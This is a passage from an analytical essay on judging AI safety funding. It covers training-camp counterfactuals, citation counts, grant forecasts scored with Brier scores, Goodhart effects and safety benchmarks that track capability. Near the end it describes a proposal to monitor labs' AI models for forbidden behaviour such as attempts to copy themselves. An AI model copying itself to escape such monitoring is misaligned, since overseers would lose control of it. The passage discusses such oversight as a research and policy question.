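Twenty hours is very little, and the writer expected that 100 hours would have led to quite different conclusions. More time would help with the first two assumptions in the detector example, but it is less clear how it would help with the other two. The writer also wondered why Open Philanthropy had funded Timaeus and not others on the list, and could not tell whether the others had applied.

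### Counting the people who stay

Training programmes seem easier to evaluate because their output is people. The organisers of AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme in which newcomers join small research projects, commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Arb Research. *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a funding appeal, gives one preliminary result, that the camp creates one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding.

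This is cheap if those researchers joined the field because of the camp. If half of them would have joined anyway, each additional researcher cost $24,000 to $60,000. If nine in ten would have, the cost rises to $120,000 to $300,000, which is not obviously a better use of money than paying an experienced researcher for a year.

In the discussion under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a former participant who had donated €5,000 thought there was a good chance he would never have entered the field without the camp. He also said that about four of the six people on his research team had attended one. His own history is decent evidence of impact on one person. His team's attendance might equally mean that the camp attracts people who are already determined to do this work.

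One of the organisers acknowledged that it was hard to know how much the camp had helped its most successful participants, and had asked Arb to interview them about it. People who loved a programme may overestimate what it did for them, and those who left the field are less likely to meet the organisers and tell them they left. A better test would be to follow applicants the camp narrowly rejected, as Bol and colleagues did with Dutch researchers who just missed a grant.

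The organisers had also paid for the assessment, and one of Arb's founders had taken part in early camps. To limit the conflict of interest, Arb gave the job to an evaluator with no connection to the camp. An organiser still advised readers to read the report sceptically and look for unsound premises.

Judging a programme by its graduates' careers is also misleading, because it counts people regardless of what they go on to do. A graduate who joins an AI company may make its systems safer or more capable, and many do some of both. A programme with ten graduates who publish competent papers on a minor problem would look better than a programme with one graduate who solves an important problem after five years without publishing.

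### Citations and official use

In 2015, a donor wrote that he had no idea whether MIRI was the right group to work on AI risk. MIRI's *Assessing our past and potential impact* advised people who wanted independent assessments to wait a year or two for academics to respond. Until then, they could look at MIRI's publications and how often other people discussed its ideas. MIRI had published seven peer-reviewed papers since early 2014. The 2009 edition of the leading AI textbook and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* both cited Yudkowsky prominently.

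Citations measure attention, which is a real achievement for a group trying to publicise a neglected danger, but they are much weaker evidence that a theorem will help anyone build a safer system. By 2015, Bostrom and one of the textbook's two authors, Stuart Russell, were also advisors to MIRI. They may well have become advisors because the ideas impressed them, but a donor who treated their citations and their support as separate endorsements would be counting the same opinion twice.

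Use by an AI company or a government is closer to impact, because someone has to act on the research, but it is also harder to see. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts*, last updated in the summer of 2026, estimate how likely various groups are to reach a stated result by the end of 2028 if a donor gives them nothing or one of several sums. This is a sensible way to include the counterfactual in a forecast, because the difference between the estimates with and without a donation is the donation's predicted effect.

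The results had to be public and specific. Forethought, a research organisation, would count as successful only if two official documents from governments or leading AI companies named its new work as a basis for action. FutureSearch considered this requirement the main obstacle, although less formal publications already cited Forethought widely and it advised staff at the companies. Transluce, which makes tools for examining AI models, had a similar problem. Several companies apparently used its tools in private, but company reports tend to name the outside groups that tested a model, not the software those groups used.

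A funder who counted only official citations would miss a good deal of influence and, in other cases, give too much credit. A ministry may cite a report to defend a decision it had already made, and a company may mention an outside evaluation mainly to reassure the public. FutureSearch's criteria exclude work published before August 2026, so even *AI 2027*, the best-known report from the AI Futures Project, would not count towards that group's result. That cutoff is right for judging a new donation, but it would make no sense for judging the group as a whole.

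### Checking the funder's own forecasts

A funder can test its predictions without measuring impact. Open Philanthropy's staff often make forecasts about a grant before they approve it, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will open offices in two more countries by a certain date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, checked these forecasts across all the causes the foundation supported. Staff had made 2,850 forecasts. Of the 1,345 that had come due, they had marked 743 as true or false.

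The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217, close to the 0.21 that untrained volunteers got in their first year in a forecasting tournament.

When half of the predicted events happen, as they did here, the score breaks down into

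Brier score = 0.25 + calibration error − resolution.

Calibration error is low if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates events that will happen from those that won't, and can reach 0.25. Open Philanthropy's resolution was 0.037, which leaves a calibration error of about 0.004. So staff judged their own uncertainty well, but they were not very good at telling which events would happen. A forecaster would get the same resolution by sorting events into two equal groups, if 69% of the events in one group and 31% in the other happened.

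Prieto suggests this is because staff usually spent seconds or minutes on a forecast. They did worst when they were almost certain. Events they gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight such forecasts. A commenter wondered whether some staff exaggerated to persuade their superiors to approve a grant.

The same person usually made a forecast and later judged whether it had come true. Staff had not yet scored 487 of the forecasts that were due, often because they were waiting for a decision on renewing the grant. These could have turned out better or worse than the rest.

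The larger limitation is what staff chose to predict. Typical questions were whether a grantee would hire analysts within three months, whether the foundation would want to renew the grant, and whether a trusted expert would call the work "very good" after two years. The last two depend on the opinions of the funder and its advisors, so a funder that overrated a line of research could still predict the answers accurately.

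### When a measure becomes a target

All these measures get worse when money depends on them. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the principle, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, that a measure stops being a good measure when people use it as a target. It can happen even when researchers are honest, because they learn which results bring in grants and gradually do more of whatever produces them.

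A funder who counts peer-reviewed papers rewards researchers for leaving out how their work relates to advanced AI, which is the part that matters most for judging impact. Journals and conferences rejected MIRI's papers more than once, commenting that the results were interesting but the motivation about advanced AI was too strange. MIRI then began to submit stripped-down papers and put the full versions online. Larks noticed something similar in a 2021 paper by researchers at Oxford and DeepMind. A blog post explained which danger from advanced AI the work addressed, but the paper never used the term for it, perhaps because of reviewers.

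The organisers of AI Safety Camp had not tried to maximise papers, and argued that donors should see the ones that appeared as a by-product. If that is true, eight papers from the camp are better evidence than eight papers from a programme that requires one from every team.

Scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, can mislead a funder about whether research made a difference. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' scores on these benchmarks with their general capability and found that many of the scores rose closely with capability. A company could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model, and a research group could win grants for progress that would have happened anyway as models improved.

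Suppose each extra point of general ability usually brings 1.5 points on a safety benchmark. A grantee reports that its new model scores 18 points higher on the benchmark than the last one, but the new model also scores 10 points higher on general ability. The extra ability would usually bring 15 of those 18 points, so only 3 may be due to the grantee's method. For a cleaner comparison, the funder can ask the grantee to test the same model with and without the method.

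A benchmark whose scores closely track capability can still be useful, since some dangers may shrink as models get better. But the link weakens the case for charitable funding, because companies already have strong reasons to improve capability. The link varies between benchmarks. In 2021, more advanced models gave more false answers on TruthfulQA, a new benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A funder has to check each benchmark separately, and again as models change.

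### Replacing trust with tests

By 2026 people were applying the term "safety-washing" to grantees as well. *We Don't Need Better Grant Officers; We Need Better Gates* warns that researchers have every incentive to "safety-wash" their work now that so much money is available, and that hiring more grantmakers will not help. It proposes holding grants in escrow and releasing them only when a laboratory passes automated tests.

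In the first test, the laboratory would use a *zero-knowledge proof* to show how it had used its computers. This is a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. Sensors on the chips would confirm that the laboratory had no other computers. In the second test, a program running on hardware that the laboratory could not alter would monitor its AI models for forbidden behaviour, such as attempts to copy themselves. If the laboratory failed either test, payments would stop within milliseconds.

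According to one reply, verifying computer use would not affect most of the money in question, because the leading companies pay for their own safety work out of revenue. Philanthropists mostly support universities, non-profits and small teams, and already ask for defined deliverables when they have little trust in a grantee. The reply still describes verification as extremely promising for governments that want to regulate AI companies.

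Even where the tests could apply, they would show only that a laboratory had done what it promised. That would be useful if the funder was worried about fraud, but a team could pass every test while running useless experiments on the computers it had declared.

Strict tests also favour work that is easy to verify. Suppose a funder pays $100,000 to any team that passes. An engineering project worth 1 unit has a 90% chance of passing, and a theoretical project worth 5 units has a 30% chance, because its results are hard to put in a form the test accepts. The engineers can expect $90,000 on average and the theorists $30,000, so researchers who could do either have good reason to choose the less valuable project. When the funder looks back, nearly all its grants will have passed, so its record will look excellent even if researchers avoided more valuable work.
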